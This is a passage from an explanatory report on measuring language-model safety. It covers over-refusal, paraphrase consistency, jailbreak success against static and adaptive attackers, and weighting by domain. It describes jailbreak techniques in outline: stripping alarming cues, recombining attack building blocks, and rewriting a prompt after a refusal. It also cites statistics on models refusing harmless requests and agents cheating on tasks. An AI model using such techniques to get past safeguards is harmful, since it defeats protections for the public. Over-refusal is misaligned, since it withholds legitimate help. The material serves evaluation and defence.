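On the standard test, the model's J is 98 − 2 = 96 points, which is exactly the sum of the two effects. No number of extra prompts in those two cells could separate them. (Since a safe answer need not be a refusal, an evaluator may prefer to count harmful answers in the top row.)

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports on a real model that behaved much like the keyword detector. The paper paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one that kept the same sensitive vocabulary. After a common form of safety training, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters blocked 98.67% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones, so its J was only 4 points. It would have looked very safe on a test with only the harmful prompts. The model was the baseline that the paper's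 own training method had to beat, so it may not be typical.

Ranking models by J instead of refusal rate can also change their order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology requests. Each set has the same protein-design task at three levels of risk, from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, with a J of 78.7 points, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

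J measures sensitivity to intent only if the wording is balanced across risk levels. Weidener and colleagues checked that no technical keyword appeared at just one risk level, but their published example of a high-risk request contains the words "toxin" and "select agent". A keyword detector might therefore score fairly well.

### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter's main experiment compares the two cells in the top row. They took 207 AdvBench prompts, after dropping near-duplicates, and 200 HarmBench prompts, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one without its triggering cues but with the same harmful aim. Ten models then answered both versions. These are the attack success rates for five of the models, with one rewrite per request:

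| | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48% | 86.96% | 4.00% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| **Mean of all ten** | **3.86%** | **87.54%** | **10.55%** | **79.10%** |

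The mean rose from 3.54% to 88.06% on 288 prompts from StrongREJECT, a list that Golchin and Wetter hadn't used to develop the rewriting.

The rewrites also changed which models looked safer. GPT-4o seemed far safer than Grok 4 on the original HarmBench prompts (0.5% against 36%) but did worse on the rewritten ones (89% against 80%). Much of the original gap may have come from differences in how strongly the models reacted to the cues.

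These results depend on the harmful intent surviving the rewrite. Golchin and Wetter had the judge check this. GPT-4o described the harm in each original request, and the judge checked the answer to the rewritten request against that description. An answer that served some other purpose should therefore have counted as safe. Answers to the rewrites also had to be practical in the real world to count as unsafe, while answers to the originals did not. Both rules tend to lower the score for the rewrites, so neither explains the increase.

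But this check shows only whether an answer would help with the original goal, not whether someone who read only the rewritten request would recognise that goal. If a rewrite hides the intent completely, a model that answers it hasn't put wording ahead of intent, because the request no longer contains the intent. The rewrites also changed more than individual words, so the missing cues may not explain the whole increase.

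Ordinary rewording has a much smaller effect. The clearest increase Zhou and colleagues found was about 6 percentage points. Either alarming words matter a great deal, or Golchin and Wetter's rewrites changed something else that matters.

*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that could help settle whether refusals follow intent or wording. It presents each of 120 high-risk intents in four versions, varying whether the prompt has explicit risk cues and how specific its details are. One score records whether the intent can be recovered from the prompt, and another whether the answer is safe. An evaluator can then look for unsafe answers to prompts whose intent was recoverable.

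The judge is another possible weakness, since GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and graded the answers. Three human experts rated 100 of the answers, and the judge matched their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 82% of the time. Even if all ten disagreements were safe answers that the judge wrongly marked unsafe, correcting them would lower a success rate near 88% by only about 10 points, which is too little to explain an increase of more than 80 points.

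Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which supplies data to AI developers and could gain if customers lost confidence in free public lists. Labelbox presents the study on its website in *The AI Safety Illusion*. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, and Golchin and Wetter have published the prompts and settings needed for one. No direct replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Developers have meanwhile released successors to most of the ten models, and Anthropic had deprecated Claude Sonnet 3.7 by the time of the StrongREJECT experiment.

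The exact percentages therefore may not apply to current models. The experiment is still good evidence that a near-zero score on AdvBench or HarmBench, as published, doesn't show that a model will refuse the same requests in calmer language. A developer can test this by running a release on both the published and the reworded prompts.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The opposite error is to refuse a harmless request because of its vocabulary. Weidener and colleagues describe XSTest (2023) as the first test devoted to this error. It has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, of ten types, that superficially resemble unsafe requests. It also includes unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well on both sets by answering everything.

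Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several over-refusal tests on six models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer test. A developer who reported only XSTest results could therefore make over-refusal look almost solved.

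Those figures count only refusals that the models wrote. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts labelled harmless, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and Anthropic's separate filter blocked another 17.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal came from the filter, so retraining the model would have left most of it in place. Reports should give the total rate that users experience and the share from each component.

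The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how often ordinary users meet a refusal, using 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3% of them, and two comparison models refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Some of the prompts may be harmful, so the right figure isn't zero. Other tests found Beam less willing to answer harmless requests on safety-related subjects, but it showed no such reluctance on everyday requests in this sample. The two kinds of test measure different things, and a report can include both.

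Safety training can cause over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) that developers train models to refuse whole requests, including their harmless parts. One training example is a request to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model trained to refuse this request may also learn to refuse harmless questions that are about filing cabinets or that begin "Explain the steps to".

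To test this, Xue and colleagues removed the harmful content from such requests and kept the rest. The filing-cabinet request became a question about how to retrieve the documents "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the harmless ones. When ordinary harmless examples carried most of the weight in training, it still refused 71%, though the rate fell to 45% for looser rewordings that dropped some of the original details.

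The remedy was to train on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general-purpose examples:

| Llama 3 after safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school maths problems | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 1.36% | 7.95% |

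The first model is clearly safer if judged only by attack success rate, but it refuses nearly every maths problem. The study used small, older models and counted refusals by keyword, so these effects may differ in size in current products.

A statement of legitimate purpose can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt claimed the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers reworded the claims to check that the effect didn't come from one phrase. On 200 requests, a model called Apertus refused 34 with the original lawyer statement and 57 with a reworded one. Both counts were far above the count with no statement, but the size of the increase depended on the wording. Tests of a cue's effect should therefore include several versions of the cue.

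### Paraphrases and flip rates

A simple way to detect reliance on wording is to phrase each request in several ways with the same meaning and count how many requests get both safe and unsafe answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on five wordings of each of 115 ambiguous requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, 53.24% of the requests got only safe answers, 21.39% got only unsafe ones and 25.37% got a mixture. An average safety score would not show how many requests got mixed answers.

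The share of requests with mixed results rises with the number of wordings tested per request. If each wording had an independent 10% chance of an unsafe answer, 18% of requests would get mixed results with two wordings and 41% with five. Answers to paraphrases are correlated, so the real increase is smaller, but the shares from two studies that use different numbers of wordings still aren't comparable.

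Chance can also produce mixed results. Uppaal and colleagues ran many of the models at their default randomness, so some would have given mixed answers even if the same wording had been sent five times. An evaluator should send the same wording five times as a control and subtract the result.

The paraphrases also have to mean the same thing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts by rewording requests from over-refusal tests. They accepted a rewording if software scored its similarity to the original at 0.60 or higher, where identical texts score 1, so requests with somewhat different meanings could pass. For each refused prompt, they looked up the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and measured how differently the model processed them. They found that models that refused more weren't always less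 consistent, so a refusal rate can't replace a measure of consistency.

The flip rate compares every variant with a baseline, one request at a time:

flip rate = (request–variant pairs whose outcome differs from the baseline) / (all request–variant pairs)

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording and 90 when they are reworded, but the ten it answers are entirely different each time. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but the outcome has changed for 20 requests, so the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate is always at least as large as the change in the refusal rate.

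*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) uses this measure to study personas. The requests stay the same while the system prompt tells the model to be, for example, a helpful pediatrician or brutally honest. On harmless requests, the personas moved Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by an average of 13.1 percentage points but flipped 21.0% of its decisions. For Llama-3.2-3B on harmful requests, the figures were 6.4 points and 12.4%. Cao tested only three small open models and didn't vary the wording of the requests, but the same formula works for paraphrases.

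### When the facts change but the scenario does not

A model that refuses everything has a flip rate of zero, so a consistency test needs to be paired with a test in which the right response changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) provides such a test for choices between actions. A model chooses among several actions in a scenario, then sees the same scenario and options with one added fact that makes the previously safe action harmful. For example, waiting before shutting down a process may be the safe choice until the model learns that the process is encrypting a file server.

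The Brittle Safety Rate (BSR) is the share of initially correct choices that the model keeps after they become harmful:

BSR = P(keeps the original action after the change | chose it correctly before)

Llama-3.1-8B initially chose correctly in 120 of 125 scenarios about limited resources, a standard score of 96%. After the facts changed, it kept the now harmful choice in 108 of those 120, a BSR of 90%. Qwen3-32B had a similar standard score, 93.6%, but a BSR of only 13.7%.

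Across the safety scenarios, the 12 models had a mean BSR of 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on everyday reasoning questions altered in the same way. Models that stuck with the original action could often still predict the harm it would cause given the new facts. Choi and Kwon asked three models to predict the consequences in 320 such cases, and they correctly predicted the harm in 271.

The BSR also depends on whether the model believes the new information. Seven models had a mean BSR of 25.0% under the standard instructions and 44.4% when the instructions described the update as unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Keeping to the usual rule may be reasonable when the only reason to break it is an unverified claim, so reports should include the exact instructions about the update with the BSR. The scenarios are multiple-choice questions about actions, so a low BSR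 doesn't show that a model's refusals follow intent.

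## Measuring how safety holds up against adapting attackers

Golchin and Wetter's figures come from a single rewrite of each request. A real attacker who gets a refusal can learn from it, change the request and try again. A static attack is a prompt written in advance and sent unchanged to the model under test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to that model's defences.

### Why blocking known attacks is weak evidence

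Published jailbreak lists contain prompts that broke some earlier model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected copied prompts to work poorly because developers patch widely circulated ones, so they adapted most of the attacks they collected. A near-zero ASR on a published list may therefore show only that the developer has patched those prompts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

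*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model working as an agent. The static test had 420 cases of prompt injection. In the adaptive test, an outside program revised the malicious instruction based on what the defended agent did. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well on the static test, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The comparison used the most successful static attack on each defence, so a poor choice of static attack doesn't explain the difference.

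The paper gives two reasons for these failures. Some defences check whether text looks like an injection rather than whether the agent is still doing what the user asked, so a reworded instruction can get past them. Others train the model on sample attacks and fail against strategies missing from those samples.

The same pattern appears in much stronger models. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Static templates had a confirmed success rate of 0.2% or less in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which another model rewrote the prompt after a refusal. The successful ones usually needed only one or two rewrites, so even a little adaptation can expose weaknesses that a large static test misses.

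Static prompts are still useful as a regression set because they can show whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability. But they can't show how hard it would be to find a new one.

### How the attempt budget changes the estimand

An adaptive attacker needs more than one attempt, so the evaluator has to decide how many to allow. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The rest of the time, at least one succeeds:

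P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01 and the attacker makes k = 392 attempts, all of them fail with probability 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 98% of the time. With one attempt, the same attacker succeeds 1% of the time. The two rates differ because the evaluator is estimating different quantities for the same attack and model.

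Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study for comparing a best-of-392 score of 0.89 with a one-attempt score of 0.31. The study tested its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and an established one, GCG, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For Generation Exploitation, a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers to each request, and the judge saw only that one.

GCG generated 500 prompts for each request before producing the one that was scored. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted a success with any of 392 of those prompts.

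They also tested repeated sampling alone, without any jailbreak. They sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful.

An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks with the same 160 requests and about 50 attempts each. On this model, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and some of the requests weren't clearly harmful. Still, most of these jailbreaks may have been no better than asking the same question 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-many score for a new attack show that it beats this resampling baseline.

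### When some requests are harder than others

The formula assumes that every request is equally easy to break. That assumption matters for these two hypothetical releases. Release A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. Release B always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of release A | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
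| ASR of release B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A looks five times as safe as B when tested with one attempt, but more than ten times as dangerous when tested with 100.

Most models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on average, but most requests are much harder than average and a few are much easier. With Beta parameters of 0.1 and 9.9, 392 attempts per request would succeed on about 31% of requests, compared with 98% if every request were equally hard. An evaluator who has measured only the one-attempt rate can't tell which of these figures to expect.

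Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation when they changed the temperature, which controls the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from zero to slightly above zero on others, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

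### Plotting success against effort

An evaluator can report the success rate at several budgets instead of choosing one. Anthropic did this for prompt injection in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

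These figures also show that the simple formula is a poor substitute for measurement. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The measured success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts. Some test cases must have been much harder than others, or failed attempts must have made later failures more likely.

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of resources. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks may also use helper models, extra computation or longer answers. Plotting attack success against dollars or hours can account for these differences. The plot should still include the number of attempts, because otherwise a fall in computing prices would make an unchanged model look easier to break.

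Measuring how long a jailbreak takes can distinguish between models that can all eventually be jailbroken. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so the eventual success rate would have been 100% for all of them. But over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time also depended on the subject, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes.

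### Why a high success rate isn't sensitivity

If an expert team attacks a new release and fails, how reassuring this is depends on how likely the team would have been to succeed against a model known to be unsafe and against a safe one. Kaur calls these probabilities q₁ and q₀, respectively. Here "safe" means that the model's risk is acceptable, so a strong enough attack may still break it occasionally.

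If the odds are even beforehand, a failed attack makes them (1 − q₀) to (1 − q₁) in favour of the model being safe. A successful attack makes them q₁ to q₀ in favour of its being unsafe. Kaur's illustrative rates give these results:

| Breaks unsafe models (q₁) | Breaks safe models (q₀) | Odds of "safe" after a failure | Odds of "unsafe" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
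| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

All three attacks break unsafe models 90% of the time, but the last one breaks safe models just as often, so its result carries no information about which kind of model the team faced. A report that gives only the success rate can't distinguish the three. Kaur measures the difference for failed attacks as

discrimination = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

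Evidence is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favor of a hypothesis. The first attack provides 3.17 bits per failure. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same 3.17 bits of evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

An unlimited attack would break every model that Davies described, so it wouldn't show which were stronger. A one-hour limit would show some of the difference, because it leaves enough time to break a model that takes 10 minutes but not one that takes 7 hours. The best budget for comparing releases is therefore one that breaks the weak models but not the strong ones, even though a larger budget would give a more alarming headline.

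In these calculations, each trial is a whole campaign, meaning one complete attempt to break a model, from a fresh start until the attacker succeeds or the budget runs out. An expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the answer to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur says a second trial must start with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Counting prompts as trials makes a result with no successful attacks look far stronger than it is. Suppose five campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail. With five trials, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Someone who treated the prompts as 500 independent trials would report 0.6%.

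To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks on them succeed. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that people agree is safe enough. The evaluator may also overestimate q₁ for the release under test, because that release may detect that the campaign is a test and behave better than the control did.

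### FAR.AI's cost to jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by the cost of breaking them. Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models through their developers' APIs. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

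The researchers began with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so each had to pass three stages in a domain:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 different requests.
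3. It had to work on at least 75% of the full set of 72 requests.

Half of the requests plainly stated a harmful purpose. The others were technical requests that did not state a purpose but had little or no legitimate use.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
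| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference for the two weaker models. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. A cost estimate based on random search can therefore greatly overstate what an expert would have to spend.

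The test conditions were nearly identical, but in the first stage Fable and Sol ran at a medium reasoning level while Grok and Gemini ran at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have helped Grok and Gemini, which did worse. In a sample that people had labelled, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts, so the true number of successful jailbreaks may be higher.

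The dollar figures depend heavily on how FAR.AI calculates them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the average cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm just one jailbreak, taking into account that many of the successful attacks are similar. Their estimate is $206 for an attacker who first screens candidates cheaply and $954 for one who doesn't. The ranking of Grok, Gemini and the two stronger models is the same under every method, so it deserves more trust than any of the dollar figures.

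The announcement also says a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok in every domain. But the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and it counts a jailbreak as universal even if it works in only one domain.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost for someone who keeps searching with the same tools, not a measured price, so it doesn't show whether Fable or Sol is harder to break. The test is also already saturated for these two companies. Their previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, so the leaderboard can't show whether either company's safeguards have improved.

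Every attack in the test was written in advance, including the follow-up messages that a few of them used. Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack against the live model, although they say such methods can work particularly well on the most robust models. So the leaderboard measures how easily an attacker can break a model by recombining known techniques. Grok and Gemini failed even that test, which is strong evidence of weak safeguards. The clean results for Fable and Sol are much weaker evidence that they would hold up against an attacker who adapts. After its campaign, which included Fable 5, AI4I concluded that even the best-tested models can still be broken by sustained automated attacks.

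### Gray Swan's one-attempt break rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models and newer ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, using attacks with one or several messages. It has results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical weapons and with biological weapons. These are the results for three models that it added in November 2026:

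| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It collects attacks from public competitions, where people adapt their prompts to the models they are attacking. But a prompt later reused unchanged on a new release is a static attack on that release.

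The competitions provide a more direct measure of adaptive attacks. In the one that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Each message counts as an attempt, so the 5.7 million attempts are far from independent trials. The participants also varied greatly in skill or persistence, since only 1,179 of them, about 26%, broke any model. An average over everyone therefore doesn't describe the strongest attackers. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, so a 0.3% rate doesn't mean that a determined attacker will probably fail. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and plotting success against the number of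 messages sent would show it.

Gray Swan's rates and FAR.AI's counts measure different things. A model that fails on 3% of attempts could easily have no universal jailbreak, because there may be no single attack that works on 75% of requests. A model can also have a low one-attempt rate despite having a universal jailbreak, if few attackers know about it.

### Making adaptive tests repeatable

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than static ones. An adaptive attacker sends different prompts to each model, and human attackers improve with practice, so a release tested in December may face stronger attackers than one tested in June. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that results from ad hoc jailbreak testing are hard to defend, and it offers a fixed classification of single-message attacks as a basis for reproducible tests.

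Evaluators can fix the procedure that generates the prompts in an adaptive test, even though they can't fix the prompts themselves. This means recording the version and instructions of any attacking model, what the attacker knows and sees, and the limits on attempts, time and money. The stopping rule matters too. Nguyen and colleagues note that if an attack stops when a judge reports success, the judge affects which answers the model goes on to produce. If the judge is wrong, an attack that would have succeeded later could end early. A second judge should therefore check the results, and attacks that were stopped by mistake should resume with their remaining budget.

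Reference models can show whether the attackers have changed. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 campaigns against an open model with fixed weights at each new release. If 4 succeed in June and 12 in December, the attackers have improved, so a higher ASR for the December release may not mean it is less safe. Rerunning the June release against the December attackers would give a fair comparison, just as rerunning an old release on a new set of prompts does. One weak and one strong reference model would also give rough estimates of q₁ and q₀.

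An attack that works once can fail when repeated, because the model's answers vary. The usual any-of-k rule counts a request as broken if at least one of k attempts works, which suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts work, which measures how reliable the attack is. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of working, the any-of-five score is 97% and the all-of-five score is 3%. Reporting both would help another team know what to expect when it tries to reproduce the result.

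Repeated campaigns take the most resources. The formula for the number of prompts in a fixed test gives about 16 campaigns per release to detect a fall in the campaign success rate from 60% to 20%, and about 300 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. Automated attackers may manage 300, but a team of human experts almost certainly can't, so human campaigns are better suited to finding large differences between releases than small ones.

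## Reporting results by domain

Most safety tests cover several domains, such as types of harm or languages, so the overall score depends on how much each one counts. If the domains have failure rates r₁, r₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Dividing all failures by all prompts still weights each domain by its share of the prompts. A test with 800 harassment prompts and 200 biology prompts counts harassment four times as heavily as biology, perhaps only because harassment prompts are easier to write.

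### When every domain gets worse and the total improves

In this invented example, a developer changes the mix of prompts between two releases:

| | Old release, old test | New release, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50 failures in 500 (10%) | 24 failures in 200 (12%) |
| Harassment | 10 failures in 500 (2%) | 24 failures in 800 (3%) |
| **Overall** | **60 in 1,000 (6.0%)** | **48 in 1,000 (4.8%)** |

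The overall failure rate fell by 1.2 percentage points even though it rose in both domains. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happened because the new test has fewer biology prompts, which the model fails most often.

Fixed weights prevent it. If each domain counts for half, the rate rises from 6.0% to 7.5%. With the new test's weights, 20% biology and 80% harassment, it rises from 3.6% to 4.8%. The size of the rise depends on the weights, but any fixed weights would show one. The published fall of 1.2 points is a rise of 1.5 points from the model's behaviour, measured at the old weights, plus a fall of 2.7 points from the change of mix. (This assumes that the prompts within each domain are as hard as before, which an overlap test can check.)

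When domains move in opposite directions, the choice of weights can determine whether the total improves, even if the weights stay fixed across releases. Suppose biology had improved from 10% to 8% while harassment worsened from 2% to 3%. With equal weights the total improves from 6.0% to 5.5%, but with the 20/80 weights it worsens from 3.6% to 4.0%. The release is better overall only if biology counts for more than a third of the total. Testing can't establish whether it should, because that depends on how bad the two harms are.

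The unit of counting can also act as a hidden weight. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested a guard, a classifier that flags unsafe steps by an AI agent, on 72 harmful interactions averaging 7.29 steps each and 125 harmless ones averaging 1.65. The harmful interactions therefore made up 37% of the interactions but 72% of the steps. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe steps it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe steps, changed little, from 0.754 to 0.776.

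### Three published designs

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) aims to give models from different developers a standard safety score. It averages each model's scores on five benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight. The benchmarks range from SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, to BBQ, with 58,492 questions, so pooling all the items would give BBQ 59% of the weight and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, also gives equal weight to its six benchmarks, which range from 289 to 2,653 examples.

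HELM Safety gives its five benchmarks equal weight, but this doesn't weight harms equally. Of its six risk categories, violence appears in four benchmarks and fraud in only two. The benchmarks also differ in how much they affect the ranking. A saturated benchmark still counts for a fifth of the score but hardly affects the order, which depends much more on a harder one such as HarmBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which draws on version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard with 81 models, marks XSTest as saturated.

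Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the company's own versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new test of common jailbreaks. The score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusals count more because the harms are severe, but a model that refuses everything can't come top because it answers no harmless requests.

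The relative weight given to safety and over-refusal can decide which model ranks higher. *FORTRESS* (2025), as first published, reported the two separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the two results equally puts o1 ahead, 86.6 to 82.1. If safety counts three times as much as avoiding over-refusal, Claude leads, 84.0 to 82.4. The models tie when safety counts about 2.2 times as much.

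Leaving a domain out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also omits data privacy, where the right response depends on context. The company says it began with harms almost everyone condemns and plans to add the others. This choice makes the index easier to defend, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether a chatbot might leak customers' details.

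Gray Swan's tracker covers nine risk areas. Five are general, such as data protection and bias, and four are catastrophic, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Its front page gives a separate figure for each benchmark and no total. A total would be hard to interpret because the figures have different units. The weapons benchmarks measure the chance that an attack succeeds. Another benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, which Gray Swan puts at 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models have also taken different numbers of tests, with 16 results for Astra and 8 for Neon, so averaging each model's available results would compare them on different sets of tests.

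### Which divisions to report

Safety results are usually divided by type of harm, and scores can vary more between types of harm than between models. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, while the domain averages included 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. An average across those two domains would describe neither accurately. The gap doesn't prove that models are worse at privacy, because the privacy prompts may have been harder or the standard stricter.

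Reporting by domain is more useful if different tests of the same domain agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, checked this on 13 open models and five benchmarks, all with harm categories based on major providers' usage policies. If "fraud" is one trait, the models' ranking on one benchmark's fraud prompts should be closer to their ranking on another benchmark's fraud prompts than to their ranking on the first benchmark's privacy prompts. Only four of ten categories passed. Fraud and adult content did well, while privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that rows labelled "privacy" in two developers' reports may not be comparable.

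Other divisions are worth reporting when they change what a reader would do:

- **Severity.** A category such as "cyber" can include both a prank and an attack on a hospital.
- **Language.** Anyone comparing Opus 4.1's English-only score with Fable 5.1's needs Fable's English results.
- **Input format.** A company whose product accepts images needs results for harmful requests that arrive as images.
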